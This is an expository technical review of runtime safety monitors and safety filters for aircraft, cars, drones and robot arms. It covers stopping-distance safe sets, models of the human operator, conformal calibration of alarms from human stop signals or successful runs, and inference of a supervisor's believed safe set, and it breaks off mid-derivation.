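# Learning safety boundaries from human feedback, and modelling the human operator in runtime safety monitors

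## Safety boundaries, runtime monitors and the human operator

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a machine in operation and warns when a safety violation is near. Engineers fit such monitors to aircraft, cars, drones and robot arms, whose behaviour nobody can fully verify before they go into use. Every monitor needs a boundary, a rule that separates conditions in which the machine can still avoid a violation from those in which it no longer can. When no engineer can write that boundary down, a person can supply examples of it by stopping a robot, blocking an action or taking the controls. If the monitor can only warn, somebody has to act on the warning to prevent the violation, so the designer needs some account of what that person will do.

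Flight testing raises both problems. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres on aircraft whose characteristics engineers know only roughly, partly to measure those characteristics. In a rudder doublet, for example, the pilot applies rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) simulated this manoeuvre with a model from the US Air Force's test pilot school. They counted a flight as unsafe once its sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity, and wanted an alert 0.25 seconds earlier so that the pilot could abort.

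The *state* is a list of quantities sufficient to predict what the machine does next. For the aircraft, these are the sideslip angle (between the direction of the nose and the direction of travel), the roll rate and the yaw rate. A *policy* is the rule by which a machine chooses its next action from what it observes. In the aircraft, the flight control system that turns the pilot's inputs into rudder movements serves as the policy; in an autonomous robot, the policy does all the steering. A *run* is one execution from start to finish. The *unsafe set* contains the states that count as unsafe, either under a specification (0.5 g) or in a person's judgement.

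### Why the point of no return comes before the failure

Staying outside the unsafe set at this moment is not enough. Consider a car driving at a wall. Its state is its distance from the wall, d, and its speed, v, and the unsafe set is contact with the wall. If the brakes slow the car at a constant rate a, it stops after v/a seconds, during which its average speed is v/2. It therefore needs a distance of

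d = v² / (2a).

A car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second (45 mph) needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. At 24 metres, it has not yet hit the wall, but no driver or computer can prevent the collision by braking. The *safe set* contains the states from which some control can still keep the system out of failure. Here, it consists of every pair of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/(2a), where a is the braking deceleration. The highest safe speed at a given distance is therefore √(2ad). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) derives the same curve and gives the extreme example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. With the brakes above, that car would need about 125 metres to stop, and its highest safe speed at two feet would be roughly 7 mph.

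If a human driver has to brake in response to a warning, how early the warning must come depends on the driver's reaction time as well as on the brakes. A driver who takes r seconds to react covers another vr metres before the car starts to slow, so the condition becomes d ≥ vr + v²/(2a). With a reaction time of one second, the car at 20 metres per second needs 45 metres instead of 25. A warning given with less than 45 metres left is too late, although an automatic brake can still stop the car in time if at least 25 metres remain.

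Aviation rules contain the same calculation. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a definition of V1 as the maximum speed during take-off at which the pilot must take the first action to stop the aeroplane within the available distance. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires V1 to allow for the speed the aeroplane gains between an engine failure and the pilot's first reaction. The companion rule on stopping distance, reproduced in LegalFix's *Accelerate-stop distance*, adds the ground covered in two seconds at V1, or about 154 metres at 150 knots. The quarter-second in the rudder doublet looks tight compared with those two seconds. The simulation does not test whether a pilot could act in that time, because no simulated pilot responds to the alert.

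### Monitors that warn and filters that act

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered a recovery three times over the radio. The pilot was unconscious and could not respond. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved him by rolling the wings level, pulling up, and recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

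The cockpit voice came from a monitor that warns. Auto GCAS is a *safety filter*, a runtime monitor that also changes or replaces the proposed action. This is close to the definition in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023). Auto GCAS had saved 13 pilots by 2023, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023).

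Filters differ in how abruptly they act. A last-resort filter does nothing until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then takes over completely. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents a gentler filter for a racing simulator, which selects a safe action as close as possible to the driver's own. At a hairpin, where inexperienced drivers often miss the braking point, it adds steering and braking smoothly. In the paper's study with 83 people, the smooth filter gave drivers a stronger sense of control, more comfort and more satisfaction than a conventional one, and was at least as robust.

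Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, took a related design into the air on a modified F-16. Their filter sends the aircraft a blend of two commands,

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command,

where λ is close to 0 deep inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge. For limits on g-force they used something simpler and clamped the command itself, in one test between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, the command stayed within the limit, and the measured load still overshot it by fractions of a g, because the aircraft takes time to follow a command. So a filter escapes the operator's reaction time but has delays of its own. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) accordingly makes enough time for sensing and switching a condition of any safe handover to a backup controller.

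### Misses, false alarms and lead time

*Lead time* is the minimum time required between an alert and the predicted violation. The *miss rate* is the share of runs that become unsafe with no alert or with one that comes too late. A *false alarm* is an alert, or a human intervention, in a run that would have stayed safe. Researchers usually report false alarms as a share of all safe runs, which is called the *false positive rate* in the definitions collected in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026).

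That convention can be misleading. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs become unsafe, and that a monitor gives a timely alert in 18 of them and a false alarm in 49 of the other 980. Its miss rate is 10% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Both rates are respectable, but 49 of the 67 alerts the operator hears are false. Lowering the alert threshold reduces misses but increases the proportion of alerts that are false.

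False alarms are also hard to count, because whether an alarm was false depends on what would have happened without the intervention. Once a pilot aborts, nobody sees the rest of the manoeuvre. A simulator makes it possible to compare the alternatives. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) simulated robot arms controlled by learned policies, saved the complete state at regular checkpoints, and restored it to try different responses from the same moment. A checkpoint counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least one half. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained such a checkpoint if the robot carried on. When a scripted recovery move (freeze, let go of the object if necessary, back off, resume) was also available, the number rose to 34. In other conditions, the same move made matters worse. The last useful moment for an alert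 therefore depends on which responses are available, as it did for the car.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms are tolerable when every alarm means stopping and starting again. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3% of the good runs before the unnecessary restarts wasted more time than it saved. This limit is low partly because failures in these experiments did little harm. Every failed run ended by running out of time, and nothing crashed. The limit would be much higher if a missed failure could destroy an aircraft.

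Even there, false alarms do more than waste time. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false "fly-up" by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". Lift doors need the opposite balance, since failing to detect a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening unnecessarily.

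### Boundaries that nobody can write down

The wall was an easy case, with one known braking rate and an obvious failure. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent et al., 2025) gives three reasons why real boundaries are harder to define. First, the environment may be too complicated or uncertain to model. A surgical robot should disturb soft tissue as little as possible, for example, but no one has a formula for how the tissue deforms. Second, the policy may be opaque. When a neural network steers a robot arm from camera images, even its developers may be unable to tell which images will make it drop an object. Third, safety may depend partly on personal preference, since people differ in how fast they will let a drone fly near them.

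The rudder doublet is a case of uncertainty. Its unsafe set is clear, but nobody knows the safe set, because that depends on how the particular aircraft responds to its rudder. A car on a wet road presents the same problem. If the brakes might slow it by anywhere from 6 to 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second is between 25 and 33 metres, and the driver can learn the actual distance only by braking.

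### The person as source of the boundary and as part of the system

When a formula can't determine a safety boundary, engineers ask people. The designers of Auto GCAS needed to know when a recovery would feel neither premature nor reckless. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated its timing and their own anxiety. The resulting threshold was 1.5 seconds, so a recovery does not count as a nuisance if starting it 1.5 seconds later would have been too late to clear the ground.

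In that study the boundary came from the pilots, but other people can also supply it. A *labeller* watches recorded or simulated runs and flags the unsafe ones. A *supervisor* watches an autonomous machine and may step in. Hobbs and Li call this being "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the machine takes no action without a person's approval. An *intervention* is any act by which a person stops, blocks, corrects or takes over from the machine. Such signals are usually *sparse feedback*, meaning that they are few and carry little detail. For example, a person might stop each unsafe run once without giving a reason.

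An F-16 pilot on an ordinary sortie is instead the *operator*, the person controlling the machine while the monitor runs. The operator is part of the system whose future the monitor has to predict. Hobbs and Li represent the human controller as a black box whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden, as they would a neural network. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) go further and treat the person and the machine as one feedback loop, in which each one's actions affect what the other does next.

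An operator's action can both control the system and provide evidence about its safety boundary. When a test pilot aborts, for example, the abort changes the flight and is evidence of where the pilot thinks danger begins. If an alert prompted the abort, though, that evidence partly reflects the monitor's own threshold.

### Four models of the operator

To predict what the system will do, a designer has to assume something about the operator's input. Here x(t) is the state at time t, h(t) is the operator's input, u(t) is the machine's action, and a(t) is the alert, which is either on or off. Designers use four kinds of assumption, and the driver approaching the wall illustrates each.

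- Fixed: h(t) = c(t), where c is a script that exists before the run starts. The driver holds the accelerator steady whatever happens.
- Worst-case: h(t) ∈ H, where H is a set of possible inputs and any of them may occur. The driver may speed up towards the wall.
- Stochastic: h(t) ~ p(h | x(t)), a random draw whose probabilities depend on the state. The driver is likelier to brake as the wall gets closer.
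- Reactive: h(t) ~ p(h | x(t), a(t), u(t)), a draw whose probabilities also depend on the alert and on the machine's action. The driver brakes because the alarm sounded, or eases off the pedal on feeling the car brake by itself.

The simulated rudder doublet uses a fixed model, since the pilot applies the same two seconds of rudder in every run. A fixed model is a special case of the others, in which the set contains only one input or one input has all the probability. A stochastic model is a reactive model in which the operator's input does not depend on the alert or the machine's action.

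If the human's possible inputs are modelled as a set H, the designer can aim to show that the system stays out of the unsafe set for every input in H. If they are modelled as a distribution, the guarantee is that it does so with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. Hsu and colleagues, who draw this distinction for uncertainty of every kind, point out that the two guarantees coincide when δ is zero and the distribution covers the whole set. Both models have weaknesses. A set wide enough to include everything a person might do can make almost any situation look dangerous, and human behaviour does not easily fit a known distribution, as Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*.

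Air traffic researchers arrived at much the same classes. Kuchar and Yang sorted 33 models for predicting conflicts between vehicles, most of them aircraft, in *Survey of Conflict Detection and Resolution Modeling Methods*. They grouped the models by how they project the present into the future. Eighteen used a single nominal path, six the worst case, and nine a spread of paths weighted by probability. Two of those nine treated the delay before somebody acts as uncertain. The survey has no separate class for predictions in which an alert changes what the pilot does. Work on road traffic has come closer to this kind of prediction. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) model the behaviour of a nearby driver as a distribution that depends on the robot car's planned path, so a driver who would otherwise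 keep going may slow down to let the robot car merge.

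## Treating a person's stop signal as the mark of an unsafe state

The most direct way to use a person's stop signal is to treat the state in which they ended the run as unsafe, and to assume that similar states are probably unsafe too. Feldman and colleagues built a warning system on this assumption in their paper on sparse human feedback. A labeller watches a policy run many times, preferably in simulation, where failures do no damage, and ends any run that looks unsafe. All other runs continue until the robot reaches its goal or runs out of time. The last state of each run the labeller ended is an *error state*, and together the error states are a sample of the ways this policy goes wrong.

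The labeller's job is easy because it doesn't require steering the robot back or demonstrating a better route. Methods that infer safety limits from an expert's demonstrations usually assume that the expert acts optimally towards a known goal. Other methods learn from stop signals alone, but they need new signals throughout the policy's training and may need hundreds of unsafe examples. Feldman and colleagues use about 25 unsafe examples to guarantee that the monitor misses, on average, at most a user-chosen share ε of the future runs that the labeller would have stopped. The guarantee requires no model of the robot and no assumption about the shape of the unsafe set.

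Treating each stop as the mark of an unsafe state also lets the labeller decide what counts as safe. A labeller who stops a drone as soon as a collision looks likely will produce a cautious monitor, but the monitor will miss any kind of danger that the labeller overlooks. The guarantee will still hold in that case, because it covers only the runs that the labeller would have stopped.

### The rank argument

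The guarantee comes from *conformal prediction*, which uses past scores to set a threshold so that a chosen error rate holds for any distribution of scores. The method assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of past and future cases is equally likely. Independent runs of one policy under unchanged conditions satisfy this assumption.

Suppose that each of 25 past error states has a score, and that a 26th error state arrives. Sort all 26 scores from lowest to highest. Because every order is equally likely, the new score has the same chance, 1 in 26, of landing in each place. The chance that it lands among the lowest 21 is therefore 21/26, or 80.8%. In general, if s(k) is the k-th smallest of N past scores and no two scores are equal,

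P(new score ≤ s(k)) = k / (N + 1).

Ties can only raise this probability. To cover a share of at least 1 − ε, the user takes

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With N = 25 and ε = 0.2, the product is 20.8, so k is 21 and the threshold is the 21st smallest score.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) asked whether a warning system tuned on 30 dangerous situations could have a provable miss rate of 5%. By ordinary statistical standards it could not, because even a perfect record on 30 situations does not rule out a higher rate. An alarm that misses 9% of dangers would still catch all 30 about 6% of the time. Conformal prediction can provide the 5% rate because its guarantee is weaker. The rate is an average over random draws, including the draw of the 30 situations used for calibration.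 It also applies to each future case separately, so misses may come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that clustering hardly matters to a driver who will face one serious collision in a lifetime, but it could matter a great deal to a company with a large fleet.

In Luo and colleagues' system, an engineer chose the score in advance, for example the predicted distance to the nearest car, and the data set only the threshold. Feldman and colleagues had no such formula, so they built the score from the stops as well.

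### From stopped runs to a warning region

Their basic score is the distance from the current state x to the nearest recorded error state:

s(x) = the smallest of d(x₁, x), d(x₂, x), …, d(x_N, x),

where d is any measure of how different two states are. A low score means that the robot is in a situation much like one that the labeller stopped. To set the threshold, they take each recorded error state in turn and measure its distance to the nearest *other* error state. Call this distance its gap, gᵢ. The k-th smallest gap becomes the threshold r, and the monitor alerts whenever s(x) ≤ r.

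For example, a drone's only relevant state might be its height, and a labeller might have stopped five runs, at 1.0, 1.4, 2.1, 3.0 and 4.5 metres. The distances from each stop to the nearest other stop are 0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5 metres. If the user tolerates a miss rate of one third, k is 6 × 2/3 = 4, so r is the fourth-smallest distance, 0.9 metres. At 3.7 metres the drone is 0.7 metres from the nearest stop, so the monitor alerts. At 5.6 metres it is 1.1 metres from the nearest stop, so the monitor does not alert.

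The rank argument does not seem to apply to these scores as they stand. The new state's nearest neighbour is found among five error states, whereas each recorded error state's is found among only four, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Engineers usually avoid such problems with *split* conformal prediction, which fits the score on one part of the data and sets the threshold on another. With only 25 stops, setting some aside is a significant loss. *Full* conformal prediction uses all the data by treating the new state as one more member of the group, so that it can also be the nearest neighbour of a recorded error state. This makes the scores comparable, but normally requires recalculating all of them for every new state the robot visits.

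Feldman and colleagues prove that nearest-neighbour scores do not need to be recalculated. Adding the new state can shorten a gap but never lengthen it, since the new gap is the smaller of gᵢ and d(x, xᵢ). Any score at or below the shortened gap is therefore at or below the original one. A threshold based on the original gaps catches every state the full procedure would, and an engineer can calculate it once, before the robot starts. In the example, a new state at 3.7 metres would shorten the last two gaps from 0.9 and 1.5 metres to 0.7 and 0.8. The fourth smallest gap would fall to 0.7 metres, which equals the new state's score, so the full procedure would still catch that state.

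With an ordinary distance, which is the same in both directions, the two procedures always agree. The proof then also gives an upper limit: barring ties, the monitor flags on average no more than (k + 1)/(N + 1) of new error states. For N = 25 and k = 21, average coverage lies between 80.8% and 84.6%, so the monitor does not buy its guarantee by flagging far more error states than the user requested. (It may still flag many safe states.)

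The resulting warning region is simple to draw. It consists of a ball of radius r around every error state, and the monitor alerts when the robot enters any of them. Balls have the drawback of bulging into places where the robot has flown safely many times. Feldman and colleagues therefore also use states from the runs that nobody stopped, and change the score to

distance to the nearest error state − distance to the nearest safe state.

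If both distances are squared, the balls turn into shapes with flat sides. For an error state xᵢ and a safe state yⱼ,

‖xᵢ − x‖² − ‖yⱼ − x‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² − ‖yⱼ‖² + 2(yⱼ − xᵢ)·x.

The squared terms in x cancel, so each such pair contributes a flat boundary, and the region becomes a union of N polyhedra. The guarantee still holds because the safe states only change the measure of difference d, and the calibration still ranks error states against other error states. An engineer can likewise replace raw camera images with a compressed representation, provided that the error states are not used to train it. A poor choice of d causes false alarms but does not affect the bound on the miss rate.

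The same calculation yields a continuous reading as well as an alarm. The *p-value* of a state is the smallest ε for which the state lies outside the warning region. It works out as

p = (1 + number of gaps at least as large as s(x)) / (N + 1),

and the monitor alerts when p exceeds the chosen ε. In the height example, the state at 3.7 metres has a p-value of 4/6 and the state at 5.6 metres one of 2/6. A pilot could easily misread these numbers. A p-value of two thirds does not mean that the drone has a two-in-three chance of becoming unsafe. It means that the state is about as close to earlier errors as a typical error would be. How likely the danger is also depends on how often safe runs pass through the same place, which the p-value leaves out unless the score includes safe data, and even then it is not a probability of failure.

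### From one state to a whole run

So far the guarantee concerns a single error state, but a monitor checks every state in a run. Successive states are strongly related, so the rank argument does not cover them as a group. Feldman and colleagues get round this by considering only the last one. A run that the labeller would stop ends in an error state, and that state is exchangeable with the recorded error states. If the monitor gave no alert at any point in the run, then in particular it gave none in the last state, and the chance of that is at most ε. Hence

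P(no alert during the run | the run becomes unsafe) ≤ ε.

If a share β of all runs become unsafe, the share that become unsafe without an alert is at most εβ. In one of Feldman and colleagues' quadcopter simulations, 52% of the runs ended in a collision. With ε = 0.2, the bound is 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.104, so at most about 10 runs in 100 would collide without an alert. A user who wanted no more than 5 in 100 would choose ε = 0.05/0.52, or about 0.096.

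The proof counts an alert in the last state as a success, even though a labeller would be stopping the run at that moment, so it guarantees no lead time beyond the labeller's own foresight. The remedy is to move the error states earlier, either by having the labeller stop runs pre-emptively or by recording the state several steps before each failure. Feldman and colleagues built the required lead time into the calibration of their flight-test monitor. The bound is also generous because it counts an alert in the first second of a run as a catch, even if the danger arises a minute later for an unrelated reason.

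### Two tests in simulation

In the first test, simulated collisions took the place of human stops, so no person labelled anything. Feldman and colleagues put obstacles in a simulated room and hid them from the quadcopter's controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and flies only the first step of the plan. The simulator ended a run at the first collision. Each state consisted of nine numbers for position, orientation and velocity. With 25 error states and ε = 0.2, none of 50 further runs with the warning system ended in a collision, while the bound would have allowed about five. The alarm also went off often, which was unavoidable because the controller crashed in half its runs.

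Fifty runs are too few to test a bound, so they repeated the whole procedure 20 times, each time with 25 new crashes and a test set of 500 runs. Across settings of ε from 1/26 to 25/26, the share of test runs that crashed without an alert stayed within εβ. This held for three scores: distance to the nearest error state, distance from the nearest safe state, and the difference between the two. The combined score raised the fewest false alarms. The score based on safe states alone raised many, because a safe run from a new starting point could be far from every recorded safe run.

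Feldman and colleagues also compared their method with standard classifiers: random forests (which combine many decision trees), support vector machines and small neural networks. These classifiers don't guarantee a miss rate on their own, so the researchers calibrated them by split conformal prediction, using 15 crashes to fit each classifier and 10 to set its threshold. At comparable miss rates, the nearest-neighbour method raised fewer false alarms than all of them except a random forest that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe examples, which did about as well. The main advantage of the nearest-neighbour method is therefore its efficient use of data, more than its accuracy. It can use all 25 crashes to set its threshold, which allows a guaranteed miss rate as low as 1/26 (3.8%), compared with 1/11 (9.1%) for a threshold based on 10.

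The second test did involve a person. A neural network steered a simulated quadcopter towards a gate using camera images, which the simulator generated from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real room. One of the authors watched videos of 200 runs and stopped 45 of them after judging that the drone had strayed too far to pass through the gate. The monitor used images of 50 by 50 pixels, compressed to 400 numbers. The researchers tried four compression methods, including principal component analysis, a classical technique that keeps the directions in which the images vary most, and CLIP, a large general-purpose image model trained by other researchers. In each of 20 repetitions, they fitted the monitor to a random selection of 30 stopped and 100 safe runs and tested it on the rest.

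The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four methods. Principal component analysis and a close variant gave fewer false alarms than CLIP or a neural network trained on the safe runs. The p-value rose in one unsafe run as the drone began to drift above the gate, and it stayed low throughout a safe run. Each method checked an image in less than 25 milliseconds.

This is good evidence that the calibration works on images, where nobody could define a sensible distance by hand. It is weaker evidence about people, because one author supplied every label for both fitting and testing. Feldman and colleagues suggest keeping separate warning regions for labellers who disagree. Each repetition also left only 15 stopped runs for testing, so one missed run changed the measured miss rate by almost 7 percentage points, and all 20 repetitions reshuffled the same 45 stops.

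### What a handful of stops cannot guarantee

The promised miss rate is an average over all the datasets that a labeller might have produced, and an engineer has only one of them. For split conformal prediction, the variation between datasets is known exactly. With 25 calibration scores and ε = 0.2, the true miss rate averages 19%, but about one dataset in eleven gives a monitor that misses more than 30%. No such formula exists for the nearest-neighbour version, so Feldman and colleagues measured the variation by drawing 1,000 artificial datasets of 30 error states each, with ε = 0.1. Coverage usually stayed close to 90%, and the spread narrowed when they used 60 or 120 error states. Even so, an engineer who has collected 25 stops cannot tell whether they give a monitor with a miss rate above or below the average. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the same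 warning about its own guarantees, and reports that its monitor did not meet them exactly in a limited number of repetitions.

The number of stops also limits how low ε can be set. Since k cannot exceed N, the lowest miss rate available is 1/(N + 1), so a miss rate of 1% requires 99 stops. If the policy fails in half its runs, a labeller can collect them in about 200 runs, but if it fails in one run out of a hundred, the labeller has to watch nearly 10,000. For a given number of runs, the lowest available miss rate is therefore highest for the most reliable policies, which people would most like to deploy, although these policies also have fewer failures to miss. When ε is set to its minimum, the threshold is the largest of all the gaps, so a single error state far from the others enlarges the ball around every error state.

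The most serious practical limit is that nothing bounds the rate of false alarms. Luo and colleagues note that an alarm that always sounds satisfies any guarantee about misses. Whether a monitor does much better than that depends entirely on its score. The false-alarm rate was below 1% in many of the settings that Luo and colleagues tried.

A robot may refuse safe actions when its safety score lacks crucial information. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a robot arm that poured from an opaque bottle, which held rice in some runs and was empty in others. Spilling rice counted as unsafe, and tilting an empty bottle was harmless. They used 50 spills to set a threshold at which the robot should go ahead with only about 12% of the pours that would end in a spill. One version of the robot predicted spills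 from camera images alone, and another also used a touch sensor in its gripper. With a full bottle, both went ahead in 14% of trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, the version with touch went ahead in 60% of trials and the camera-only version in 18%. A camera cannot show whether the bottle is full before any rice comes out, so the camera-only robot could limit spills only by refusing most pours.

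A driving study found a similar trade-off on a larger scale. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, on simulated driving. Each model was given the car's front-camera image with its planned path drawn on it, and judged whether the path would lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. Without calibration, the models flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the unsafe frames. After calibration on unsafe examples with a target of 90%, they flagged 89.6% and 88.4%, but also about half of the safe frames. About one test frame in six was unsafe, so roughly three in four of the first model's alerts were false.

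Marques and colleagues also tried the standard form of conformal prediction, which calibrates a single threshold on safe and unsafe frames together. Detection of unsafe frames fell to 70.9% and 66.7%. Safe frames are far more common, so they dominate the joint calibration, and the success rate can be 90% overall but much lower on unsafe frames. Guaranteeing a limit on missed unsafe frames therefore requires calibrating on unsafe frames alone.

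### Calibrating on successful runs instead

Many recent failure detectors for robots are instead calibrated only on successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, explain why. Their robots learn tasks such as folding a towel by imitating people, and such robots can fail in too many ways to list. In the simple task of putting a square onto a peg, a single policy dropped the square early, dropped it late, failed to pick it up, and left it tilted in several directions. Collecting a representative set of failures would be slow and expensive, and for some robots dangerous.

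The same rank argument applies to the other group, the successful runs. Each run produces a series of scores that rise when the robot meets something unfamiliar. The researchers average these series and add a margin wide enough that a new successful run stays below the resulting threshold from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α, so the false-alarm rate is at most α. The false-alarm rate again has a floor. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a detector that uses 19 successful runs and α = 0.05. That gives k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score in any of the 19 runs, and 19 runs cannot support a false-alarm rate below 5%.

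This calibration leaves open how many failures go unnoticed. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a bound on missed failures would require examples of failure, which they chose not to use. Their detector raises an alarm only when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions look uncertain at the same time. They tested it on five tasks with three kinds of threshold, two of which come with a guarantee about false alarms. With those two, it caught 72% and 59% of failures. With the third, which has no guarantee, it caught 91% but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs.

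The table compares monitors calibrated on unsafe cases with monitors calibrated on successful runs. Marques and colleagues count single frames, and the others count whole runs.

| Monitor | Calibrated on | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marques and colleagues, first model | unsafe frames | 90% | 52% |
| Marques and colleagues, second model | unsafe frames | 88% | 45% |
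| Kim and colleagues, camera only | spills | 86% | 82% |
| Kim and colleagues, camera and touch | spills | 86% | 40% |
| Römer and colleagues, time-varying band | successful runs | 72% | 16% |
| Römer and colleagues, constant threshold | successful runs | 59% | 13% |

The tasks are too different to rank the monitors. The four monitors calibrated on unsafe cases have nearly the same detection rate, but their false alarm rates range from 40% to 82%. The two calibrated on successful runs raise far fewer false alarms but miss between a quarter and two fifths of failures.

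Even the false-alarm rates of Römer and colleagues were higher than the 1 to 10% they had requested. Their guarantee applies to successful runs under familiar conditions, but the tests included blocks of new sizes, a rope in new positions and other changes. Xu and colleagues saw a more extreme case on real robots. When they crumpled the towel beforehand and left an unfamiliar spatula beside it, the detector, using thresholds from ordinary runs, sometimes marked most runs as failures, including ones in which the robot folded the towel. Those successful runs were often slow and jerky, so the alarms had some basis, but an operator would still have had to deal with them.

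Other researchers qualify their guarantees in similar ways. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calls its bound approximate once the robot moves on to new tasks, and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) calls its own approximate because it omits the small-sample correction, the "+ 1" in the formula for k. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the operator's behaviour among the threats to its guarantee, along with worn hardware and drifting sensors. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare for such changes by adding runs with extra clutter or reworded instructions to the calibration data. This improved detection in simulated and real tests, but they do not claim that the altered runs restore exchangeability. Calibration on stopped runs has the same weakness, and Feldman and colleagues derive a bound on how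 much coverage it can lose.

An engineer with examples of both safe and unsafe states can calibrate both error rates, but the monitor then has a third possible output. Marques and colleagues set one threshold for "unsafe" and another for "safe". When a frame meets both, the monitor returns both labels, which amounts to "don't know". This happened in 38% of frames with one model and 34% with the other. They count these frames as alarms, which is why their false-alarm rates are so high, but they suggest that a car could respond to these frames more mildly than to a clear danger. Calibrating both error rates does not make the score better at telling safe from unsafe, but it does show how often the score fails to separate them.

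The choice between the two calibrations is partly practical. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* defends bounding only false alarms on those grounds, though such a bound suits a robot that folds towels better than a drone flying near people. Habit seems to play a part too, because some researchers have labelled failures and still calibrate on successes. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) learns its score from both successful and failed runs, but takes its threshold from the successful ones. *FailureSpot* (2026) also takes its threshold from successful runs, even though people went through its recorded runs frame by frame and marked the moment when the robot first clearly went off course. These marks are close to what a labeller's stop provides, and enough of them could support a bound on misses.

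The annotators for *FailureSpot* also marked the time of recovery when a robot went off course, recovered by itself and finished the task. A labeller who stopped those runs at the first deviation would have added their last states to the error set. The monitor would then have learned to warn about situations that the robot could handle, and nothing in the data would have shown that the stops were false alarms.

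## Treating an intervention as evidence of what the supervisor believes

Even a needless stop gives some information about how the supervisor expected the robot to move. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of supervisors based on this idea. Psychologists have found evidence that people predict how objects will move by roughly simulating the motion in their heads. McPherson and colleagues assume that a supervisor does the same with a robot, and steps in once the imagined robot can no longer avoid an obstacle. An intervention is then evidence of what the supervisor believes about the robot, and that belief may be wrong.

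The practical aim is to save the supervisor's attention. One person may have to watch a team of robots, and each needless intervention distracts that person from the robots that need help. If an engineer can work out where a supervisor thinks danger begins, the robots can turn away from obstacles before they reach that point.

### The supervisor's own safe set

McPherson and colleagues describe an idealised supervisor who has an internal model of how the robots move. This model implies a safe set, which may differ from the true one. To compare the two, they use a *value function* V(x), which gives each state a number, for example the closest the robot will come to an obstacle if it does its best to stay away. (Engineers calculate V by reachability analysis, which works backwards from the obstacle to the states that can no longer avoid it.) The robot is truly safe while V(x) is above zero.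 The supervisor has a different value function, V_S, and may want a margin μ as well, and so steps in when V_S(x) falls to μ. False alarms occur in states where

V_S(x) ≤ μ but V(x) > 0.

Real people are less exact, so the *noisy* idealised supervisor intervenes at μ + w, where w is a random error drawn anew from a normal distribution for each judgement.

The car approaching the wall shows how to recover a belief from interventions. If the car is at distance d and speed v, and its brakes slow it at rate a, its value is the distance left over once it has stopped:

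V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a).

Suppose the brakes really slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, and a supervisor has taken over three times. The table gives the distance that would be left between the stopped car and the wall under three candidate beliefs about the brakes. A negative number means the car would hit the wall.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance at takeover (m) | Left over if a = 8 | Left over if a = 5 | Left over if a = 4 |
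|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 28 | 13.9 | 5.5 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 45 | 20.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |

The middle candidate makes sense of all three takeovers. This supervisor acts as if the brakes were weaker than they are and wants about five metres to spare. The statistical method formalises this judgement. It treats the values V(x₁), …, V(x_p) at p interventions as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any candidate, the most likely μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those values. With these estimates, the likelihood of the interventions is

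L = (2πe σ̂²)^(−p/2),

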